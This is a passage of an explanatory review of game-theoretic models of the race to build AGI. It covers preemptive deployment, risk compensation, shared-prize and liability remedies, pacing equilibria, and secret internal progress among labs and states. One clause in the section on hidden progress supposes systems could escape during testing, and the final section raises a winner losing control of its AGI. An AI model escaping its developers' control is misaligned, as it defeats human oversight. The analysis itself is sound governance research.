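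Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models and to set up an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide two further layers of oversight. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, though it leaves open turning its measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, signed it but called it only "a start".

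Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. This follows almost directly from modelling the accord as a change in safety effort that leaves the reward for speed unchanged. In practice, an audit could slow a company if a bad result delayed its next model. But the accord sets no penalty for a bad result and does not require companies to publish it, so any delay would depend on the company's own board or on outside pressure.

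The model is more informative about how much safety effort can achieve without a limit on speed. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%. The labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using all their remaining computing power. The probability of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4.1% for the same share of safety research under a common rule.

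Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If labs learned 25% more from each month of this research and kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs speed up in response, so it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation described a stronger version of this response, in which competition could cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough.

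If the accord's four layers became law, the audits would be compulsory, but each company could still choose its speed. Competition law would be a further obstacle to a common limit on research, because it normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Even the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

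## Deploying early to keep a rival from arriving first

In Gan's model, the race ends when a lab's AI reaches a fixed level of capability. A developer may also be able to choose when to finish. It can deploy a powerful system it does not yet understand, or keep studying it and risk a rival deploying first.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analyse this choice for two states. Each state's knowledge of the technology grows at random, so a follower may catch up. At every stage, a state either waits or chooses how capable a version to deploy. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but the state understands it less well, so it is also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. As a state learns more, it can reach the same capability with less danger.

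### When a follower gambles

A much simpler example shows what drives the follower's choice. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, and a disaster leaves both with 0. The follower has a crude system. If it deploys, it wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails harmlessly and the leader wins. If the follower waits, the leader wins with a safe system. Deploying therefore changes the follower's expected payoff by

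we − d(1 − e)

The follower gains e if it turns a defeat into a win, and loses 1 − e if it turns a defeat into a disaster. The table shows how high its chance of winning must be for the gamble to be worthwhile.

| Enmity | If the risk of disaster is 20% | If the risk of disaster is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 1% |

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model. A follower cuts corners if the rivals are highly adversarial and it is not far behind. It holds back if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or its technology is weak.

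A follower that catches up has more to lose, because it now has an even chance of winning safely if both players wait. It also understands its system better. Suppose each player has time for one attempt before a safe version is ready. A follower that is still behind has a system with a 30% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster, while one that has caught up can build an equally capable system with a 3% risk of disaster.

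At an enmity of 0.6, the follower in an uneven race gambles, which creates a 20% risk if the leader waits. If the players are level, both deploy the better-understood system, and the total risk is about 5%. At an enmity of 0.3, the follower in an uneven race waits, so there is no risk, but level players still deploy, with the same 5% risk. Catching up therefore reduces the risk at the higher level of enmity but increases it at the lower level.

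The follower's gamble can also give the leader, which would otherwise wait for a certain win, a reason to deploy early. At an enmity of 0.6, the leader expects a payoff of 0.62 if it waits while the follower gambles, and 0.72 if it deploys its own 3% version first. The total risk if the leader deploys first is about 16%, slightly lower than if it waits, because a quick win would prevent the follower's gamble.

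Earlier experiments on contests offer some support for the idea that a follower will gamble. According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often take greater risks when they have little chance of winning or when more of the reward goes to the winner. But risk-takers in these contests do not usually endanger everyone else, and the experiments do not involve states.

The leader might instead offer the follower something in exchange for not gambling. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the example, the gamble is worth 0.10 to the follower and leaves a waiting leader 0.38 worse off, so both could gain from a deal. The follower would still have to find it worthwhile to keep its promise after receiving the discoveries.

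### How safer technology can invite more risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and the follower's system has a 10% chance of winning and a 20% risk of disaster. The follower waits. If safety research then halves the system's risk to 10%, the follower finds it worthwhile to deploy, and the actual risk of a disaster rises from zero to 10%.

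At an enmity of 0.9, the follower would have deployed either way, so the same research cuts the actual risk from 20% to 10%. Stafford and colleagues similarly conclude that if rivals are not yet deploying the most dangerous technologies, making those technologies safer does less good than one would expect and can do harm.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* is more reassuring about the worst case, in which a safety improvement raises the total risk. Seatbelts and bicycle helmets may encourage some recklessness but usually make people safer overall. In the group's related model of AI competition, the worst case can occur only if the safety improvement helps at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice.

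That judgement applies less well to systems that developers are holding back entirely. Companies in the group's model trade performance against safety along a curve, whereas the follower in the example switches from not deploying to deploying. A small improvement can therefore cause a large change in risk if it changes that decision.

### The value of waiting

Investment theory also explains why a player might hold back. Suppose a factory costs 10 to build and is worth 11 today. In a year it will be worth either 16 or 6, with equal probability. A company that builds now gains 1. If it waits a year and builds only when the factory is worth 16, it has an even chance of gaining 6, for an expected gain of 3. Waiting is better because the company can avoid building a factory worth only 6.

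If a rival would take the whole market during that year, waiting is worth nothing and the company should build now. But competition does not always make companies hurry. Weeds (2002) found that when a technology's value is uncertain enough, two rivals may both delay before they start to race.

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a bigger possible loss, which would normally strengthen the case for waiting, does not do so for AGI if the loss falls on everyone, whoever deploys it.

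### Deploying at an expected loss

In Tan's model, AGI is worth V if it is safe, which happens with probability s. Deploying it costs I. If it is not safe, each player loses D. The loser of the race gets a share f of the value and the winner gets the rest. The expected payoffs are

First to deploy: (1 − f)sV − (1 − s)D − I

Other player: fsV − (1 − s)D

A player prefers deploying to coming second if the first payoff is larger. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − s)D, appears in both, so it cancels. What remains is

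V > I / ((1 − 2f)s)

Call this value the preemption point. It does not depend on D. Whether deployment is worth its risk is a different question, because then the player compares the payoff from deploying with zero. The loss no longer cancels, and deployment is worthwhile only if

V > (I + (1 − s)D) / ((1 − f)s)

This is the break-even point. With s = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10 and nothing for the loser, the preemption point is 12.5 and the break-even point is 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, a player that deploys expects to lose 14, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 20 if its rival deployed first. Tan calls the range between the two points the "suicide region".

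Raising D from 100 to 1,000 moves the break-even point to 262.5 but leaves the preemption point at 12.5. In this model, a greater danger widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, because some deployments that were worth the risk no longer are. It doesn't make anyone deploy sooner.

Even a player that waited for its own break-even point would deploy too early for the pair, since it counts its own loss but not its rival's. Their combined payoff becomes positive only when AGI is worth more than

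(I + 2(1 − s)D) / s

which is 62.5 in the example. The firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also race at an expected loss, but there the cause is the number of competitors. Tan's result needs only two players.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back. With the same numbers, the threshold for a first strike would be 37.5, and it would rise with D. The AGI case instead assumes that a player that waits will see its rival deploy.

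### If the rival would also wait

If neither player in the example ever deployed, each would get zero, which is better than losing 14. A player that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first, so a larger disaster favours restraint. Tan replies that the model describes players who have not yet decided whether to race, whereas in a race already under way each player expects the other to keep going.

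Restraint is harder to sustain if the value of AGI keeps rising. Once it passes 37.5, deploying is better than never deploying, even for a player that trusts its rival. Each player then wants to deploy just before the other. Knowing this, each wants to deploy slightly earlier still, and this reasoning repeats until deployment moves back to a value of 12.5. Tan's formulas do not model this process and cannot predict when a player will deploy, because they compare payoffs at a single moment without calculating the value of waiting.

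*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that repeatedly choose whether to race or hold back. Higher risk, faster safety progress or more patient firms can widen the range of conditions in which holding back is an equilibrium, and never narrow it. Firms that face a low risk and discount the future heavily race forever. The size of the danger can therefore matter a great deal when players interact repeatedly and can respond to each other.

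### If the rival's system would be safer, or less safe

The cancellation also requires both players' systems to be equally dangerous. Suppose a player's system is safe with probability s if it deploys now, and its rival's would be safe with probability s′ when the rival deployed. If the loser gets nothing, the preemption point becomes

(I + (s′ − s)D) / s

The table keeps s at 0.8 and I at 10.

| Chance that the rival's system would be safe | Preemption point if D = 100 | Preemption point if D = 1,000 |
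|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.25 | Any value of AGI is enough |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 85% | 18.75 | 75 |
| 90% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 100% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The rival's system might be safer because the rival would deploy later. Tan assumes that safety improves with time spent on research, at a diminishing rate. If two years of research have brought it to 80%, another six months would bring it to about 87%. A player that expects its rival to take those six months has a preemption point of about 21 instead of 12.5, and a larger D would raise it further. The size of the disaster has no effect on the preemption point only if the rival would deploy at once. If the rival would wait until its system was perfectly safe, the preemption and break-even points coincide, and nobody deploys at an expected loss.

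A player that thinks its rival is careless has the opposite incentive. In the top row, it deploys sooner to prevent a worse system from arriving, and it has more reason to do so as the danger grows. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have presented their own companies as safer or more trustworthy developers. If two rivals each believe they are the safer developer, at least one is wrong, but both have a reason to deploy early.

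Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race on its own. It might convince players that D is larger, but D does not affect the preemption point when both systems are equally safe. If players also believed that their own systems were safer than their rivals', they would speed up. Tan's conclusion is too strong if players learn from the disaster that AI is less likely to be safe than they thought. Lowering s from 0.8 to 0.5 for both players raises the preemption point from 12.5 to 20, because each is less likely to enjoy the prize.

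Monitoring could help by showing each player how soon its rival can deploy. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a player that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability at the expense of safety. Tan argues that a player that knows its rival is far from ready can wait until deployment is worth the risk. But near the end of the race, a follower could learn from reliable monitoring that it is about to lose, and gamble by deploying an unsafe system or attacking the leader's project.

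### Sharing the prize

If the loser gets part of the prize, coming second is less frightening. The table uses the earlier example, with D = 100.

| Loser's share | Preemption point | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

If the loser gets a 40% share, no player deploys at an expected loss, and deployment begins exactly where it benefits the two players together. A worse disaster requires a larger share for the loser, about 49% if D is 1,000.

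If the players share the benefits equally, neither wants to deploy first, even if AGI is perfectly safe, because the first to deploy bears the burden of deploying and the other gets just as much. Tan accepts the risk of too much delay, arguing that society can recover from a late AGI but not from global ruin. That argument is weaker for disasters that people could survive.

Under this remedy, as under the windfall clause of Bova and colleagues, the winner might refuse to pay. The payment must also compensate the loser for what it fears losing. A company might accept a share of the profits, but a state that fears military domination might not consider money enough.

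### Making the developer liable

Another approach is to make the player that deploys an unsafe system pay a penalty P that its rival does not pay. The expected penalty does not cancel, so with no prize-sharing the preemption point becomes

(I + (1 − s)P) / s

In the example, a penalty of 100 raises the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. A penalty of 200, or 2D, raises it to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the pair. Liability therefore delays deployment but doesn't remove the fear of losing, because a player that deploys at 62.5 still expects to lose 20 after counting the penalty, the same amount it would lose by coming second.

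Nobody could collect the penalty after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system, so Tan proposes collecting the money in advance. The developer would deposit it with an independent custodian, or use a catastrophe bond, and would get it back after a safe deployment. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, even if no disaster followed.

This rule differs slightly from the formula, in which the developer pays only if its system is unsafe. If the developer always lost its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 40 would deter it as much as the formula's penalty of 200. The rule could therefore work with much less money, provided that the certifier could recognise a safe system.

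If the disaster is global ruin, even the smaller deposit could be more than any company or government can afford. Tan acknowledges that a deposit of 2D is unrealistic in that case and sees liability as more practical for severe but survivable disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A smaller deposit would still raise the preemption point. But someone must have the power to collect it, and collecting it is harder if the developers are rival states.

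### Paying for safety through cooperation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary scheme in which an intermediary would help AI labs share computing power, data and research that does not give away a competitive advantage. The intermediary would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. As safety improved, the break-even point would fall until it met the preemption point.

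Labs would join only if the fee were smaller than both their gain from cooperating and the cost of arranging the deal themselves. They might also bypass the intermediary after meeting through it. Kapelko proposes excluding any lab caught doing so, because the lab would save half of one fee but lose its share of all later deals.

Cooperation also speeds up the race, so the fee has to cover the damage this causes. Suppose AGI is worth 20 to each of two labs, that value grows at a rate of 50% a year, and a deal raises it by 5%. Together the labs gain 2, but AGI arrives about five weeks sooner. With D at 100 and safety research progressing as before, the lost research time adds about 3.2 to the labs' combined expected losses. A fee that covered this increase would exceed their gain, so they would refuse the deal.

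If the value of AGI grew twice as fast, the same deal would save only half as much time. The fee would fall to about 1.6, and the labs would accept. But if D were 1,000, the fee would still be about 16. The scheme therefore works poorly when the possible disaster is very large compared with the prize. A lower fee would attract the labs, but it would not cover the damage from the deals the intermediary promoted.

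The research must also improve safety without making AI more capable. Kapelko warns that some alignment research improves both safety and capabilities. If too much of the money funds such work, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety.

Kapelko proves that the range in which labs deploy at an expected loss eventually disappears if the research stays separate enough from capability work and the loser gets some share of the prize. With a 10% share and D at 100, safety must reach 98.75% for the range to disappear. If the loser gets nothing, some of the range remains unless safety is perfect. Safety must also improve before a lab deploys. In the 10% example, the preemption point starts at 15.6 and AGI is already worth 20, so the scheme would begin too late unless something else was holding the labs back.

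## Races with an unknown finish line, a shared prize or no finish line

Whether to deploy early depends on how soon a rival could finish. In a race to AGI, a player may not know even its own distance from the finish line. It may also expect to do reasonably well in second place, or doubt that the race has an end. Each possibility changes how much a lead is worth and how long restraint can last.

### A line somewhere between 0 and 20

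Suppose that AGI requires somewhere between 0 and 20 units of progress, and that every position in this range is equally likely. A player has made K units of progress and has not reached the line, which must therefore lie in the remaining 20 − K units. Its chance of reaching the line in the next small step, per unit of progress, is

1/(20 − K)

This is a hazard rate per unit of progress rather than per unit of time. It is 5% at the start, 10% at K = 10 and 50% at K = 18. Multiplying it by the player's speed gives the hazard rate per year, so a player at K = 10 who advances two units a year has a hazard rate of 20% a year.

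The average distance left is half the remaining range, so it falls from 10 units at the start to 5 at K = 10 and 1 at K = 18. A player that has gone further without success therefore has more reason to continue. If the prize is worth 8 and each unit of progress costs 1, a lone player at the start expects to spend 10, so it never begins. A player that has already reached 10, perhaps because it could sell what it built along the way, expects to spend only 5 more, so it continues.

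The chance of reaching the finish line depends on what the player believes about its distance. If that distance follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 units, the chance stays at 5% per unit however far the player has come, much as in the memoryless patent races.

A player may also doubt that the line exists. Suppose it starts out thinking that its approach has a 50% chance of never producing AGI and that, if the approach does work, the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20. After K units of progress without reaching the line, its chance of reaching it per unit of further progress is 1/(40 − K). This rises only from 2.5% at the start to 4.5% at K = 18, when the player should think there is a 9% chance that the line is still ahead.

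### One line for everyone, or one each

The value of a lead depends on whether the rivals are looking for the same finish line. Suppose the leader is at 10, the follower is at 6, and both advance at the same speed. If one line applies to everyone, the leader has already shown that it is not below 10. The follower cannot finish in the next four units, and the leader will have moved further ahead by the time the follower reaches 10, so the follower has no chance of winning.

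If each player instead has its own line, placed independently between 0 and 20, the follower has a 7% chance of reaching its line in its next unit and wins the race 36% of the time. This is closer to how luck works in most patent-race models, where any firm still in the race can make the discovery.

With a common finish line, the leader's progress is also bad news for the follower. A follower at 6 that knew nothing about its rival would expect to need 7 more units. Once it learns that the leader has reached 10 without finding AGI, it expects to need 9 more.

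Preemption therefore still occurs when the finish line is unknown, and it can be stronger when the racers share the same line. In the patent race where experience raised the hazard rate, a large enough prize kept the follower in the race, but here no prize does so unless the follower can go faster than the leader.

A follower that advances twice as fast draws level at 14. The line has a 60% chance of lying beyond 14, so the follower has a 60% chance of winning. If both players knew that the line was at 12, the leader would be certain to win, and if they knew it was at 18, the follower would be. Uncertainty about the line can keep a fast follower in a race that it would abandon if it knew the line was close.

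AI probably falls between the two cases. Developers that scale up similar systems are following much the same path, while a laboratory with a different method may have its own finish line.

A race can also end at an unknown time. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the rules of the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which a race lasts nine rounds on average. A player cannot make the race end sooner by going faster, but its speed affects whether it is ahead at the end.

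### An unknown line that marks a disaster

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which the unknown finish line is a disaster for both firms. The two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. If the more advanced firm crosses an unknown level of technology, both firms lose all future profits. Progress by a firm that is behind adds no danger, because the leader has already passed those levels safely. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

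Suppose the disaster is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 10%, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them by 4%. When both advance, each gains 6% per unit, so their best joint choice is to stop at about 3.3, where the risk of disaster also reaches 6% per unit. But a firm that went on alone would gain 10% per unit, so the race continues to 10, where the risk is 10% per unit. The chance of a disaster by then is 50%, compared with 17% if both had stopped at 3.3.

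Both firms stop by 10, provided each can see immediately when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will have no reason to continue alone. The shared danger limits this race, but at a point well beyond the one that would be best for the two firms.

### What the runner-up keeps

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose between a safe pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The loser may keep part of the prize. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and has the same role as enmity. Each state loses C in a catastrophe, and C can be greater than 1.

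The leader's lead is Δ. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where σ measures how much luck matters. A state that races while the other pauses benefits as if it had gained an extra 0.15 of lead.

With a lead of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and a winner-take-all prize (W = 1), the leader wins 73% of the time if both states pause, so pausing has an expected value of 0.27 for the follower. If the follower races instead, its chance of winning rises to 62%. When C = 2, a win by racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, so racing has an expected value of 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34 and the follower races. When C = 3, the expected value of racing falls to 0.25 and the follower pauses.

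If the loser keeps 30% of the prize (W = 0.7), the follower's better choice at C = 2 changes from racing to pausing. Pausing is worth 0.49 to the follower and racing is worth 0.46.

The table extends the calculation to both states and to other leads, keeping σ at 0.1.

| Lead | Winner's advantage | Both pausing is an equilibrium if C is above | Both racing is an equilibrium if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|
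| 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 3.9 | Never |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 | Never |

When the states are level or nearly so, the two ranges overlap. If they are level, with W at 1 and C at 5, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the follower does. In the winner-take-all case, the follower still races unless C exceeds 3.9, even though it wins only 18% of the time when it does. The risk of catastrophe when only the follower races is 2.7%, compared with 15% when both race.

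In every row, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a larger role. Doubling σ to 0.2 in the second row, for example, lowers the two thresholds to 1.2 and 1.4.

Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so even if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, only safely. The model therefore describes a safer race and cannot show that states would give up the technology. Roussel and colleagues also interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but σ cannot represent that doubt in a model where one state always builds it.

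They also argue that states are coming to see C as higher, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are signs of concern, but a state deciding whether to pause has to weigh them against the advantage of winning. Roussel and colleagues report a counterexample from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a one-sided moratorium: shortly after a public call for a ban in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

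### A prize for partial success

A second prize can have the opposite effect if it rewards research instead of compensating the loser. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model teams that must invest to have any chance of success. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, the team finds AGI with probability

a·x/(b + x + y)

Here a is the team's highest possible chance of winning, and b measures how hard the research is. The teams' chances can add up to less than 1, so all of them may fail. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as it can without expecting to lose money.

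If each unit of investment costs c, a team is willing to invest until the total from both teams reaches a/c − b. The team with the higher figure invests the whole amount, and the other stays out because it would lose money by investing. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the investing team invests 1.5 and has a 30% chance of finding AGI.

Now suppose a government offers a prize worth 0.4 for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, and the team's best possible chance of producing one is also 0.5. The team raises its investment to 2.5. Its chance of finding AGI rises to 36%, and it has another 36% chance of winning the smaller prize. (The formula that Naudé and Dimitri give for the chance of AGI would put it at 50%, because it counts the value of the smaller prize as part of that chance.)

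Naudé and Dimitri recommend intermediate prizes, which governments could offer by commissioning research, because they expect more investment to produce a better and safer AGI. Their model has no measure of safety, so it cannot test that expectation. In the model, an intermediate prize makes AGI more likely, which they acknowledge makes public control more urgent. They also recommend taxing AI, which has the opposite effect. In the example without an intermediate prize, a 40% tax on the value of AGI cuts the chance of finding it from 30% to 17%, and a 60% tax stops the research.

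The prediction that only the strongest team enters depends on that team wanting to win. If it cared about profit instead, it would invest only 0.58 when alone, so a weaker rival could also enter. Against a rival that has a = 0.4 and still wants to win, the stronger team invests 0.4 and the rival 0.6. Their combined chance of finding AGI is 22%, so two teams can be less likely to find it than a single team that wants to win.

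As evidence that few teams would compete, Naudé and Dimitri noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American machine-learning patents. Eight years later, five AI developers signed the White House accord. Five is a small number, but in the model, when every team simply wants to win, more than one competes only if the strongest teams are exactly equal.

### Profits without a finish line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists who wrote *Racing to Ruin*, removes the finish line altogether. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can change its speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). If a firm's capability is A and its rival's is B, it earns

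e^(αA − βB)

per year, where α is larger than β. A lead raises a firm's income, but the follower keeps earning too.

The danger depends on the safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety work can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a firm can race. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate of a shared disaster never falls as the gap grows, and in most versions it rises. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain unsafe until the threshold catches up with them. Pacing means advancing at speed g to stay level with the threshold.

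The simplest version has a constant hazard rate λ anywhere above the threshold. Suppose two firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and discount future profits at a rate r. For each unit of current yearly profit, the two paths are worth

Both race forever: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

Both pace forever: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff. A firm that paces gives up 1 − g units of progress a year, each of which would have raised its profits at the rate α. But if its rival paces too, the firm avoids the losses, at the rate β, that the rival's extra progress would have caused.

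If the rival races regardless, nothing offsets the progress a firm loses by slowing down, so slowing down is worthwhile only if λ is above the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α.

The table uses an example from the paper, rescaled to years, with α = 20%, β = 10%, r = 30% and g = 1/2. The lower cutoff is 5% a year and the upper cutoff is 10%.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
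|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 | 4.0 | Racing |
| 9% | 3.4 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 3.1 | 4.0 | Pacing |

At 3%, a firm can guarantee itself at least 4.3 by racing, so the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. At 9%, both firms prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone. At 12%, the leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because the leader's capability determines the danger. Slowing down reduces the danger only until the rival catches up, but that is worth the lost progress.

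The middle case resembles what some heads of AI companies say they want. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. These remarks don't commit the companies to anything, however, and a company that would in fact keep racing could make them too.

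If the danger grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective" hazard rate, which is the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. In the paper's example, the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by about 3.2 percentage points for each year the firms race, which is equivalent to a constant 9%. If a leader one unit ahead slows to the threshold's speed for two years, until its rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader's future profits are worth 3.40 times its initial yearly profit. They would be worth 3.45 times that profit if it had raced throughout, so slowing down benefits the leader only if the rival slows down too.

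When pacing works and one firm has a small lead, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up. This reverses the usual patent race, in which the leader works harder than the follower or makes it quit. The follower here doesn't have to finish first to earn money, and its progress adds no danger while it stays behind.

A late start can make pacing impossible. In the example with a constant 9% hazard rate, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if the threshold can catch up with them within about 15 months. If the wait is longer, they keep racing, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and would still be in danger while they waited.

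If safety research raised the threshold at 90% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%. But if the danger rises gradually from zero, there is always some range of danger in which racing is an equilibrium, even when safety research is almost as fast as racing.

In the model, both firms also know where the threshold is, but AI developers disagree about what current safety work can handle. A company that places the threshold higher than its rival does might believe it is pacing while the rival sees it as racing.

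### How hidden progress weakens restraint

A firm can secretly break an understanding if it keeps its most capable systems inside the company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a lag of L years between building a system and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys. If a firm secretly races while its rival paces, it gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival then races too, but both firms now move at the same speed, so the lead is permanent.

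The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can last in the example, again with a constant hazard rate.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% | 0.4 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing can last at any lag |

Secrecy matters most just above the lower cutoff, where pacing is only slightly better than racing and a small temptation is enough to make a firm stop pacing. A firm could therefore benefit from letting outsiders report on its unreleased systems, which would give its rival less reason to suspect it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an evaluation group such as METR could report from inside the company. The calculation assumes that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, which is optimistic for systems that could escape during testing or that companies already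 use in their own research.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that cannot restart once they stop. In one version, each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, even though they would rather have stopped together.

They then suppose each firm also suspects that its rival might never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is intermediate, firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. A firm could also keep going until it detects that its rival has stopped, and faster detection makes this more attractive by shortening the wait. Some improvement in detection can therefore lead firms to wait, so that both stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only when detection is fast enough.

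### Restraint when the race can end

A firm that speeds up in a race with no end has to deal with its rival's response, whereas a race with a finish line can end before the rival has responded. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares these situations for two countries that can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace.

Suppose each country gains by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If they know which round is the last, both accelerate in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Holding back in the round before wouldn't change this, so they accelerate then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the number of rounds is unlimited or unknown, patient countries can hold back because each expects the other to retaliate if it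 accelerates.

AGI could end the game, but nobody knows when, so Abraham and colleagues give it a fixed chance of arriving in each round. Suppose arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and each country loses 10 when AGI arrives if either or both have accelerated. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of arriving first. If AGI arrives in the current round, accelerating alone is worth 74, mutual restraint is worth 60 and mutual acceleration is worth 50.

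If the countries could choose only once, both would accelerate and get 50. Now suppose they choose every round, and once either accelerates, both do so in all later rounds. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, a country that accelerates first expects 0.2 × 74 + 0.8 × 50 = 54.8. That is less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint, so restraint can last. If the chance is 60%, accelerating first is worth 64.4 and restraint fails. The threshold is about 42% per round.

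This example leaves out the income the countries earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues show that this income can help sustain restraint if it is higher when both countries hold back than when both accelerate. The income matters more the longer the countries expect to wait for AGI.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs choose their speed only once, so they cannot retaliate against a lab that breaks the common rule, which means the rule needs outside enforcement.

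However, repeated decisions alone do not produce restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, though both would grow faster if they cooperated. Both repetition and the prospect of new weapons or preemptive strikes strengthen their reasons to compete. Cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time.

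Uncertainty about the finish line does not always sustain restraint either. Suppose the two countries advance one unit per round toward a line that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. They know that AGI will arrive by the twentieth round. They would both accelerate in that round if they reached it, so the same backward reasoning rules out restraint from the start. If the line's distance instead follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20, there is no last possible round, and the 5% chance of reaching the line in each round is low enough to sustain restraint.

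Real governments are unlikely to reason backward through twenty rounds or to be so sure of the latest possible date. In Silipo's experiment, cooperation tended to break down near the finish line rather than at the start.

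## Would arriving first bring a decisive and lasting advantage?

In most finish-line models, the first to arrive wins the whole prize, though in a few the runner-up keeps part of it. For AGI, the usual justification is that arriving first would bring a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. But the advantage might be too small, rivals might catch up before the leader could use it, or the winner might lose control of the AGI it had built.

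### Why the gain might be decisive

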